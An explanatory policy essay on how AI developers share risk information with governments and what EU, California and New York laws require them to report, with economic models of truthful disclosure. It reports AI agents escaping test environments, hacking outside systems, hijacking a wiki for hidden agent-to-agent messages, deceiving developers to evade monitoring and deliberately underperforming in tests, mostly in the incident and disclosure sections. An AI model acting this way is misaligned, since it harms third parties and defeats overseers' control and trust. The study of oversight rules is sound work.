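Besides intelligence about attackers, security agencies can give AI companies practical advice from their long experience of guarding sensitive facilities, as CSET notes. They can do this even when they have to withhold intelligence that would reveal its source, because a company can fix a weakness without knowing how the agency learned that attackers plan to exploit it.

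For chemical and biological weapons, officials can run the tests themselves instead of sharing secret information with companies. CSET describes work by CAISI and the national laboratories on evaluations that use classified data. This work builds on a 2024 agreement between the Commerce and Energy departments. The testers can then warn the developer about a dangerous subject without sharing the test answers.

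Weaknesses in safeguards are easier to share in full, because the company owns the system that needs fixing. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says that government testers had access to the company's systems at several stages of development. It credits the testers with deep expertise in national security and with finding weaknesses that the company then fixed.

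Both sides also need to know whom to contact. CSET suggests that the Forum could act as a point of contact for the industry, so that an agency with an urgent warning would not have to find the right person at each of six companies. CAISI is an obvious contact for the government, but the turnover among its directors in 2026 probably made it harder for companies to build a relationship with it.

### Anthropic and the nuclear weapons agency

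One of the best-documented exchanges concerns nuclear weapons. In April 2024, experts at the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains the American nuclear arsenal, began testing whether Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet would reveal dangerous nuclear information, according to Axios' *Exclusive: Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top-secret environment. The pilot later covered Claude 3.5 Sonnet and was due to run until February 2025.

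The NNSA could not simply give nuclear secrets to a private company, and Anthropic wanted to keep its users' conversations private, so the NNSA shared something less sensitive, a list of signs that a conversation might concern weapons development. The NNSA developed the list over a year of testing, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). Anthropic used it to build a classifier, a program that sorts harmless conversations about nuclear subjects from worrying ones.

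FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk of nuclear* reports that Anthropic tested the classifier on more than 300 artificial prompts instead of real conversations, and that the NNSA checked whether it had judged them correctly. The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and raised no false alarms. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* gives the classifier's overall accuracy as 96%.

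These figures also give a rough idea of what was in the test. Since there were no false alarms, the overall error rate of 4% must consist entirely of missed harmful prompts. If h is the share of harmful prompts in the test, then

h × 5.2% = 4%, so h ≈ 77%.

About three quarters of the prompts were therefore harmful, whereas harmful conversations are presumably very rare among real users. In a test of 300 prompts, only about 70 would have been harmless, and finding no false alarms among so few is statistically consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 4%. At that rate, 100,000 harmless conversations about nuclear subjects would produce 4,000 false alarms. The test is good evidence that the classifier can recognise the signs on the NNSA's list, but weak evidence about how often it would flag harmless conversations, such as a physics student's.

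Anthropic has since used the classifier on real conversations with Claude, and says early data suggest it works well. The artificial test could not show whether the classifier would catch someone who knew the warning signs and avoided them.

Anthropic planned to share its approach with the Forum so that other developers could build similar safeguards with the NNSA, according to *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership*. The Forum's February 2026 update mentions new resources on cyber and biological risks, but no nuclear classifier.

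### What a one-way report cannot do

To build this classifier, Anthropic needed knowledge that the government held, and needed it before anything went wrong. A law requiring the company to report nuclear incidents could not have provided that. The Frontier Model Forum's brief of May 2026 distinguishes information sharing from mandatory incident reporting in general terms. Companies and officials can share information at any time and in both directions, whereas a mandatory report follows an event that meets a legal definition and goes only from the company to an authority. Sharing also suits near misses and odd signs too minor for a formal report.

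The brief warns that companies will share less if taking part in an exchange triggers a duty to report. This is probably true, but also convenient for the industry. If legislators exempted everything companies discussed in the Forum, a company could warn its five rivals about a serious failure without telling the government. Legislators could avoid this by basing the duty to report on how serious the event was, whether or not the company had already shared it.

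Either side can stop a voluntary exchange or withhold information from it. Agencies can't force companies to share what they hold back, or be forced to warn them about threats that intelligence officials prefer to keep secret. Officials might also help some companies more than others. This is a realistic concern given the Trump administration's hostility to Anthropic, but confidentiality makes it hard for outsiders to find out whether it has happened. Members of Congress with security clearances could ask agencies which companies they warned about a threat, and when, without making the threat public.

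## What must companies report by law, and what do the laws miss?

A company with a legal duty to report must disclose every event the law covers, whereas in a voluntary exchange it can choose what to share. The EU and California already require frontier developers to report, and New York will from 1 January 2027. The US federal government had such a requirement for less than fifteen months.

### The American duty of 2023

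President Biden created the federal reporting duty in Executive Order 14110, which he signed on 30 October 2023. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. The order covered companies developing or planning to develop a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about five times the estimated total for GPT-4. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower.

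These companies had to tell the federal government, on a continuing basis,

- what training they were doing or planning, and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the model's weights, and what security they had
- how the model had performed in red-team tests, for example on biological weapons or on exploiting software flaws, and what the company had done about the dangers.

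Anyone who acquired or held a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and total computing power. This gave officials a second way to find a frontier project, since the company that trains a model often doesn't own the cluster it uses.

The order covered much of what Belfield wants companies to share before training, but it did not require incident reports. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a regulation for quarterly reporting, but had not finalized it when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The companies' reports never became public, so it is hard to say how much officials learned from them. Since the revocation, the states have done most of the American lawmaking on the subject, although the White House made a new reporting demand in October 2026.

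### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP counts as posing "systemic risk" unless the provider can show otherwise. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will, so the notice can arrive before training ends.

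Providers must also publish a summary of their training data and tell businesses that build on a model what it can and cannot do, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Developers of open-source models can be exempt from some of the documentation duties, unless the model poses systemic risk.

Article 55 requires providers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", together with possible remedies. The Act does not turn this into a number of days. The Code of Practice does, for the companies that signed its safety and security chapter. The first report is due within

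- two days if the model's involvement led to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of model weights
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights.

The deadline is counted from when the company learns that its model was involved. Until the incident is resolved, the company must update its report at least every four weeks, and it must file a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Meta refused to sign the Code and has to meet only the Act's vaguer standard, so a regulator would find it harder to prove that Meta reported late than that a signatory such as OpenAI did.

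The AI Office must protect trade secrets and other confidential information it receives. Fines can reach 3% of a company's annual worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million.

### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers "frontier developers", who have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. Most of the duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, including that of affiliated companies, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

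Large developers must publish a framework that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and of the role of outside evaluators. They can redact trade secrets and security details, but they must explain each redaction and keep the full text for five years. Every three months, they must also send a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models to the Office of Emergency Services, the state agency that coordinates the response to earthquakes and wildfires.

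All frontier developers, large or not, must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. The law defines four kinds:

1. Someone gains access to a model's weights without permission, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
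4. A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count.

A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

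These definitions leave out events that most officials would want to know about. If a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of the most capable model, the developer would not have to report the theft under the first heading until somebody was hurt. SB 53's whistleblower section uses a wider definition that includes weight thefts that damage property, so the drafters had evidently considered thefts that injure no one. Under the EU's Code, developers must report a serious theft of weights within five days, whether or not anyone is harmed.

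Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from California's public-records law. The state's Office of Emergency Services must publish combined, anonymous information about incidents once a year. The first report is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's official schedule, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. Until then, the public has no official count of the incidents companies have reported.

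Only California's attorney general can sue over a breach of SB 53. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation and applies only to large developers. A well-funded start-up with a frontier model and little revenue must still report incidents, but the law sets no fine if it doesn't.

### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's law on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment identifies large developers by revenue instead of computation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeats California's definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident almost word for word, so it has the same gap for stolen weights.

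Its deadline is much shorter. A developer must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe that it has. The second condition prevents a company from delaying its report by keeping an internal investigation open. Reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's banks and insurers.

Large developers must also register with this office before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. They must name their offices, three contacts and, if privately held, everyone who owns 5% or more. Registration lasts two years. The office publishes a list of registered companies and charges them for its costs. An unregistered company risks a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which would be small for a business with revenue above $500 million. The maximum penalties for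 failing to report an incident are higher, at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, but like California's, they apply only to large developers.

RAISE exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries from public-records requests. However, the exemption for summaries mistakenly cites section 1421, when the duty to send them is in section 1422. A journalist could argue that the exemption therefore doesn't cover the summaries, although the legislature's intention is clear and the law elsewhere requires the office to protect these documents.

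New York's office can also add reporting rules, for example on what a company must disclose after an incident. If the first reports contain too little information, the office can require more without a new law. California's law gives its Office of Emergency Services no such general power.

### The rules side by side

| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
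|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | August 2025; fines possible from August 2026 | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who is covered | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market; incident reports for systemic-risk models, normally above 10²⁵ FLOP | Developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | As in California, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York |
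| Routine information | Notice of a systemic-risk model; documentation on request; under the Code, a safety framework and a report on each model | Public framework and release reports; confidential summaries of internal-use risk | As in California, plus registration |
| Incidents to report | Serious harm to people, infrastructure, property, the environment or fundamental rights; under the Code, also serious cyber breaches | Injury from stolen weights or loss of control; catastrophic harm; dangerous deception of the developer | As in California |
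| Who receives the report | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Deadline | "Without undue delay"; under the Code, 2 to 15 days | 15 days; 24 hours to a suitable authority if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours; the same 24-hour rule |
| What stays confidential | Trade secrets and other confidential information | Incident reports and internal-use summaries | Incident reports and internal-use summaries |
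| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation, large developers only | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation, large developers only |

### An invented incident

Suppose a Californian developer with annual revenue of $2 billion has trained a model with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It sells the model in New York and Europe and has signed the Code. Its own engineers also use the model as an agent that writes software. At 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027, they discover that over the weekend the agent got out of its working area, broke into the computers of a warehouse in Rotterdam and restarted a conveyor belt, which broke a worker's arm. They shut the agent down.

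The first report is due to New York's Department of Financial Services by 9 a.m. on Thursday 4 March, because the developer has lost control of a frontier model and a person has suffered bodily injury. The second is due to the AI Office in Brussels by Saturday 6 March, because the break-in is a serious cybersecurity breach under the Code. California, where the developer has its headquarters, may not receive a report until Tuesday 16 March.

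If the engineers had found a copy of the agent still running in the warehouse, with the belt moving and people nearby, both state laws would have required the developer to warn an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Neither law names that authority, so the developer's lawyers might have spent part of Monday deciding whether to warn the FBI or the Dutch police.

The reports would also differ in how much they explain. A company filling in either American form must give the incident's date, state why it qualifies, describe it briefly and plainly, and say whether it involved internal use. The company could do this in a paragraph without explaining the cause. The Code requires a description of the chain of events and, in the final report, an analysis of the root cause.

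No report would go directly to a US federal agency. Either state office could forward its copy to the federal government but would not have to. The public might first see any information about the accident in January 2028, when both states are due to publish anonymous information covering 2027.

If the belt had hit a stack of televisions instead of the worker and caused $40 million in damage, the American laws might not require a report. Nobody would have been hurt, and the loss would be far below $1 billion. The laws would then require a report only if the agent had deceived its developer in a way that showed a higher catastrophic risk. The developer would be the first to judge whether it had, and might well decide that it had not. The developer would still have to report to the AI Office within five days.

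The American definitions depend on how much computation went into a model, so they cover even a model that has never been on sale. Companies and officials disagree about whether the EU's AI Act covers such a model, and the incidents of July 2026 have made that disagreement urgent.

### How the EU has used its powers

Before 2 August 2026, the Commission depended on companies to give it access to their models voluntarily. In May, OpenAI offered to let it examine its GPT-5.5 Cyber model, but Anthropic had not given it access to Claude Mythos Preview after four or five meetings, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. The Commission can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself and order a company to take specific measures.

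The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August. That must be a mistake, because the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, had already described the requests in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, an interview published on 26 August.

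One set of letters went to developers of some of the most advanced models. It asked how they

- protect a model, physically and digitally, against theft by people or by AI
- give outside evaluators access
- deal with safety recommendations from outside the company
- monitor how customers use a model after release.

Virkkunen did not name the recipients. She said the Commission had not written to every provider because it had been in close dialogue with some for months. The second set went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data or had ignored informal questions about copyright.

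The word "demand" may overstate how binding these letters are. Each carried the title "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler. Euractiv reports that companies have a legal duty to answer, but that a company that ignores the first request will receive a second before it can be fined for not replying. Mondaq notes that each request must warn the recipient of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A company can therefore gain some time by not replying, but it takes a greater risk by giving an incomplete or misleading answer.

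The AI Office can also learn about companies from other people. It has opened complaint and whistleblower tools, and a panel of 60 independent experts supports it, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. These sources matter because a regulator can only request information it knows to ask for.

By 11 October the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese. Arab48 says the replies were about safety and security, whereas Euractiv and Mondaq link the figure of 30 to copyright. The Commission had not announced any breach of the Act.

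#### The July incidents

OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Commission privately about the hacking incidents in their cyber tests before the public heard of them, officials said in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. But in October the Commission found the companies' voluntary accounts insufficient and demanded more detail, according to a Euronews report relayed by Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. It is not public whether the demands were simple requests or formal decisions. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, describes the Commission's step as an investigation and adds that lawyers dispute whether the Act applies.

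Küsters and Herbosch disagree about whether the EU AI Act's reporting duty covers the attack by OpenAI's agents on the platform Hugging Face. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market, though not tests in real-world conditions. For this reason Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, concludes that the attack probably falls outside the duty. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, takes the opposite view but warns that future incidents may not be reportable. A Commission official told Euronews that the Act can apply if a model breaks out of its test environment and affects the EU market.

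The official's reading fits the purpose of the exclusion better. Legislators presumably wanted researchers to be able to experiment without filing paperwork, and that reason no longer applies once a system being tested has broken into someone else's computers. But the critics have a good argument from the wording, because "testing in real-world conditions" in the Act means a planned trial outside the laboratory, which doesn't describe an escape well. Companies won't know for certain which events they have to report until a court or the legislators settle the question.

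#### How serious is serious?

Even where the Act clearly applies, a company has to decide whether an incident is serious enough to report. The Commission confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that OpenAI filed no formal report about a security incident known as RubyGems. The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv notes that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be, so the missing report does not prove that OpenAI broke the law.

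OpenAI did file a report on another case, in which its agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to send each other messages. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, confirmed this in The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* and said that such reports are "not just a tick-box". He would not say when the report arrived. The takeover happened in the spring, so the date would show what OpenAI understood by "without undue delay". Because the Commission kept the date confidential, other companies could not learn from it how long a delay the Commission would accept.

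### The gap over internal deployment

In both of those cases, the regulator already knew which company to ask. When a company deploys a model internally, the regulator may not know even that. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem. To find out whether a law applies to a company, the regulator needs to know how much computation the company used, what its model can do or how employees use it. Only the company has these facts, and the regulator can demand them only if the law applies.

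The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill from September 2025, would let the Energy Department request a developer's code, training data and model weights, far more than any of the three enacted laws provides. But officials would first have to know that the developer existed and was covered. The bill's ban on deployment without an evaluation applies only once a model leaves the developer's custody, so a company could run a powerful system internally for years without anyone noticing.

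Under the laws enacted so far, this matters much less for the best-known developers than the argument suggests. A company that has released a frontier model has shown that it is a frontier developer, and its revenue is often easy to estimate. The California and New York duties then cover all its frontier models, including those it has never released. The regulator lacks information about what these companies run internally, but there is little doubt that it has jurisdiction over them.

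The circle is a problem when a company has no public model. New York's registration rule helps a little, because a large developer breaks the law if it doesn't register, but the office can't fine a company it doesn't know exists. The revenue test leaves another gap, which more information would not close. A laboratory that sells nothing is likely to have revenue below $500 million, unless an affiliate's revenue raises the total. Such a company would not owe either state a registration or a summary of internal-use risk, even if it announced that it had the most capable model in the world.

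Kwon and Casper argue that the EU AI Act covers most internally deployed models, because it treats a model as being on the market when its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service, including for the provider's "own use". They rely on Recital 97, which exempts purely internal processes in some cases but adds that systemic-risk models should always be subject to the relevant duties. Recitals explain a law but aren't binding, however, and a model that a company uses only in San Francisco has a weak connection to the EU. If the argument holds, the duty to notify the Commission within two weeks would require companies to report these models before anyone asked, so the Commission would depend less on already knowing about them.

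#### What the confidential summaries can show

The summaries that SB 53 and RAISE require are the most direct attempt to close the gap, because companies must tell a regulator about internal use before anything goes wrong. The duty to send them applies to any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, however limited that use is. Kwon and Casper object that neither law defines "extensive" internal use, but this is less damaging than they suggest, because "extensively" appears in the rule about what a company's public framework must cover, not in the duty to send summaries.

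Their stronger objection is that the reports are hard to verify. The office receives a summary written by the company, but not the test data, methods or incident logs behind it. Neither law empowers the office to inspect the systems and compare them with the summary. Both laws prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which should discourage outright lies, but they excuse statements made reasonably and in good faith.

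OpenAI probably acted in good faith in July 2026. If it had not noticed the gap in its monitoring of runs with tools, or had not understood the gap's importance, even an honest summary in June would have left it out. An inspector who compared a list of all runs with a list of monitored runs might have found the gap, but neither state law provides for such an inspector. The next step would be to require independent audits, which some legislators have begun to consider.

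Timing is another limit. Kwon and Casper give the example of a system that a company assesses in January and then changes every day in February, by training it further and connecting it to more tools. No single change may seem important enough to disclose, yet by March the system can be very different. UK AISI's estimate from February 2026, that the time horizon for cyber tasks doubles every 4.7 months, gives an idea of the scale. Over the three months between two summaries, that rate implies growth by a factor of

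2^(3/4.7) ≈ 1.56,

or more than half. The estimate describes the frontier as a whole, and an individual company's internal model may improve in larger and less regular steps. California's law also allows a large developer to replace the quarterly schedule with another "reasonable" one of its own choosing. In New York the office has to agree.

The summaries go to an emergency agency in California and a financial regulator in New York, and neither is likely to have many people who can tell a sound evaluation of an AI agent from a weak one. New York's office is allowed to share summaries with other government bodies, so it could ask CAISI for help. SB 53 expressly allows California's office to forward incident reports and whistleblowers' reports to the federal government, but that provision does not mention the internal-use summaries. A cautious official might conclude that the summaries cannot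 be shared outside the office, where only staff with a specific need to know can read them.

The EU's rules have similar limits. If a company never places a model on the market, the AI Office mainly receives the company's general safety framework, which the Code defines as a high-level description. The company must submit the detailed report on evaluations and capabilities only when it places the model on the market. The AI Office can request more, but Kwon and Casper point out that it must first suspect there is something to request.

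The American order of 2023 offered one way around this difficulty by requiring reports from the owners of large computing clusters as well as from developers. Clusters are hard to hide, and a cloud company that rents one out has less reason than the developer to conceal who uses it. A regulator would learn the cluster's address and the customer's name from such a report, and so would know whom to ask about what a model can do, which the report itself would not cover.

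## When does a company have reason to report truthfully?

Regulators can rarely check the reports that these laws require, so the reports' accuracy depends largely on whether a company gains or loses by telling the truth. Economists have two standard models of this problem. In the first, nobody can check a company's claims, so the government can believe only vague ones, and sometimes none. In the second, the government can check the claims, and companies reveal everything voluntarily. AI companies' reports fall somewhere between these two cases.

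### Advice from an interested party

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models an adviser who knows more than the decision-maker but wants a slightly different outcome. Economists call the adviser's messages "cheap talk" because a false message is no harder to send than a true one.

Suppose the adviser is an AI company and the decision-maker is a government. The company knows how risky its new model is, on a scale from 0 to 1, while the government knows only that every value is equally likely. After hearing from the company, the government chooses how strict the rules should be, on the same scale. If the risk is t and the strictness is y, their losses are

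- government: (y − t)²
- company: (y − t + b)².

Both want stricter rules for a riskier model, but the company always wants them weaker by b, and the government knows this.

Exact figures can't be credible here. If the government believed any figure it was given, a company with b = 0.05 and a risk of 0.60 would report 0.55 and get exactly the rules it wanted. The government would expect this and stop believing the figures. Broad categories can be credible because a company could understate its risk only by claiming a much lower category, which might get it weaker rules than it wants.

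For the categories to work, a company whose risk lies exactly on a boundary must be indifferent between the two neighbouring messages. This requires each category to be 4b narrower than the one below it. With N categories, the narrowest has a width of 1/N − 2(N − 1)b. That width has to be positive, so the company can credibly send at most the largest number of messages N for which

2N(N − 1)b < 1.

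With b = 0.05, the left side is 0.6 for three messages and 1.2 for four, so three is the limit. *Cheap Talk* (Dean 2017) derives formulas that put the cuts at 1/3 + 4b and 2/3 + 4b, or about 0.53 and 0.87. The government responds to each message by choosing the midpoint of its category.

| Message | Range of risk | Width | Strictness the government chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 to 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.27 |
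| Medium | 0.53 to 0.87 | 0.33 | 0.70 |
| High | 0.87 to 1 | 0.13 | 0.93 |

A report of low risk therefore covers more than half the scale, from nearly harmless models to average ones, while a report of high risk is fairly precise. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare explains this pattern with the example of an adviser who wants a stronger response than the decision-maker does. The categories have to widen in the direction the adviser is tempted to exaggerate, because a vague claim is less useful to someone who wants to make it falsely. An AI company is tempted to claim that its risk is low, so its reports of low risk are the vague ones.

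As b grows, the company can credibly communicate less. At b = 0.1 it can send only two distinct messages, and at b = 0.25 or more it conveys nothing, because a company with a dangerous model would always claim to have a safe one.

The government's average loss is 0.083 if it learns nothing, 0.031 with the two messages at b = 0.1 and 0.016 with the three messages at b = 0.05. The company also suffers from not being believed. Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007), in *Noisy talk*, note that the company's average loss always exceeds the government's by b². At b = 0.05, the company's loss is about 0.018, compared with 0.0025 if it could bind itself to tell the whole truth. A company that doesn't yet know how risky its next model will be should therefore welcome a reliable check on its honesty, such as an outside audit, but it may no longer want one once it knows the model is dangerous.

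Blume and colleagues also found that an unreliable channel can help. If messages are sometimes garbled, the receiver reacts less strongly to them, so a company has less to fear from admitting a high risk. When b = 0.1 and about one message in 126 is garbled, the government's average loss falls by less than 3%. That gain is too small to justify garbling safety reports on purpose, but the result shows that a milder reaction to bad news can make people more willing to report it.

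The original proof that such categories exist contained errors, but Kono and Kandori (2021) supplied a correct one. The laboratory study *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* (2009) found that people revealed less as their interests diverged, which the model predicts, but still revealed more than it predicts. This may be partly because people are reluctant to lie. It would be unwise to count on the same reluctance in a company, where several people edit a report and lawyers approve it.

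Nobody can measure b for a real company, but it surely varies by subject. A developer wants to keep spies away from its model weights almost as much as the government does, so officials can trust much of what it says about attackers. Its interests differ more from the government's on whether to delay a profitable release.

The model may even be too optimistic, because it assumes that a company with a risky AI system wants fairly strict rules for itself. If every company prefers weaker rules, however risky its system, cheap talk conveys nothing. *Signaling Games* (Sobel 2007) illustrates this with job applicants, who would all claim to be good workers if the claim were free and employers believed it.

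### When silence counts against a company

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately studied sellers who can stay silent but can't lie, for example because buyers can check what they say. Sobel explains that these sellers voluntarily disclose all their information.

Suppose five companies have models with risks of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and each can prove its own figure. If they all stayed silent, the government would assume each had the average risk of 0.5. The companies at 0.1 and 0.3 would do better by publishing, so they do. The average among the remaining three is now 0.7, which gives the company at 0.5 a reason to publish too. That raises the average to 0.8, and the company at 0.7 follows. Only the riskiest company is left, so the government can infer its risk even if it stays silent. Economists call this process unravelling, and it doesn't require a reporting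 law.

The unravelling argument needs several conditions that AI companies don't meet. Most importantly, a company must be able to prove its good news. Sobel gives the example of a pianist, who can show that she plays at least as well as she just did but can't prove that she plays no better, since she may have played badly on purpose. Similarly, an AI company can prove that a model is able to break into a computer by letting officials watch it do so. But it can't prove in the same way that the model is *unable* to, which would be the reassuring fact, because a failed attempt may only mean that the testers used the wrong method or that the model underperformed deliberately. The safest company therefore can't distinguish itself from the others, so the unravelling doesn't start.

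The government must also know that the company has the information. A company that never ran a test has nothing to publish, and from outside its silence looks the same as concealment. Suppose that half of all companies have measured their model's risk, and that they can prove the result but can't prove that they never ran a test. A company will publish only if its risk is below the average c that the government assumes for silent companies. That average includes the companies with no results, so it solves

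c = (0.5 − 0.25c²) / (1 − 0.5c), which gives c ≈ 0.59.

In that case, about 41% of the companies that know their risk stay silent, and these have the most dangerous models. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (2009) examines whether sellers test too little or too much when testing and reporting cost money. Under a voluntary system, an AI company that expects bad results has a reason not to test.

Unravelling also requires everyone to agree on what counts as good news. An exceptional score in a hacking test worries a regulator but may impress investors and customers who want the most capable model. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to announce new capabilities, which probably helps governments learn about them. They have no such reason to disclose a broken filter or a monitoring gap, because neither impresses anyone.

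Disclosure also has costs, but moderate ones are not enough to prevent unravelling. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) shows that full disclosure remains possible unless the cost is so high that some firms would be worse off disclosing than letting everyone assume the worst about them. A company might be in that position if it had to publish a working attack to prove its point, but usually not if it only has to write to an official in confidence.

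Finally, the audience has to draw the right conclusion from silence. Most restaurants don't post their hygiene grades unless the law makes them, even though diners could treat a missing grade as a bad one. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had people play a simple disclosure game in a laboratory, without most of the complications of real markets. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. Officials get little such feedback, because they rarely learn what a silent AI company knew. Even when they suspect the worst, they need legal power to act on that suspicion.

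### What concealment costs

Since silence alone won't expose AI companies, a government has to make concealment cost more than disclosure. In the simplest case, reporting pays if

p × F > C,

where p is the chance that the authorities discover and punish the concealment, F is the penalty and C is the cost of disclosure.

Suppose a company discovers a serious failure two weeks before it plans to release a product. Reporting the failure would delay the release by two weeks, and each week would cost $10 million, so C is $20 million. If the penalty is $100 million, reporting is cheaper than concealment once the chance of punishment exceeds 20%. If the penalty is $1 million, the most California can impose for one violation, concealment is cheaper even when punishment is certain.

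This understates the risk of concealment in one respect. A company that keeps a failure secret avoids the $20 million only while the secret holds. If the failure comes out, the company is likely to face the delay anyway, as well as the fine and a further loss of trust, R, because it hid the problem. If d is the chance of discovery, and every discovery leads to a fine, reporting pays when

d × (C + F + R) > C.

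The table gives the chance of discovery above which this company should report.

| Fine (F) | Loss of trust (R) | Reporting pays if the chance of discovery exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 0 | 95% |
| $1 million | $30 million | 39% |
| $100 million | 0 | 17% |
| $100 million | $30 million | 13% |

When the fine is small, nearly all the deterrence comes from reputation. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025) models reputational pressure in an industry without effective regulation. In its model, journalists watch developers' safety practices and tell users, who can then refuse the product. This is plausible for a chatbot that gives customers dangerous advice, but reporters can seldom see how a company uses an AI system internally.

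Reputation can also discourage reporting. A company that monitors its models well and reports ten near misses may look more dangerous than a careless rival that notices none. Keeping reports confidential reduces this problem, as does publishing only industry-wide totals.

The chance of discovery also depends on how far ahead the company looks. *No news is good news* models a manager who can disclose bad news at any time but risks costly litigation if the news reaches the public by another route first. Suppose that a hidden failure has a 5% chance of coming out each month. The chance that it comes out within a year is

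1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%,

but within three months it is only 14%. With a $1 million fine and a $30 million loss of trust, the threshold is 39%, so a company that thinks a year ahead would report. An executive who cares only about closing a funding round in three months would not. A $100 million fine lowers the threshold to 13%, just enough to change that executive's mind.

A board can't calculate these numbers precisely, and most companies don't decide whether to obey the law by arithmetic alone. The calculation is still useful for comparing government remedies, such as raising the penalty, lowering the cost of reporting or making discovery more likely.

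### Penalties for false or missing reports

A fine for false statements makes lying more expensive, so a report is no longer what economists call cheap talk. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most earlier research into models in which people can withhold information but not lie, and models in which they can lie freely. It studies the realistic case in between, where people can lie but face a penalty for it. A penalty that grows with the size of the lie should help most, since a company would then lose more by calling a dangerous AI model harmless than by slightly misstating a number.

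Such fines work best on precise claims. A regulator can prove that "the model failed all 50 attempts" is false, but would struggle to prove that "we consider the residual risk acceptable" is false. Heavy penalties for false statements may therefore lead companies to make fewer precise claims. A regulator can prevent this by requiring companies to report numbers, dates and test conditions on a form.

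Penalizing a company for failing to report incidents it knew about gives it a reason not to look for them. A company with poor monitoring will discover fewer incidents and so have fewer to report. A duty to report therefore needs to be paired with a duty to monitor, with penalties for neglecting either.

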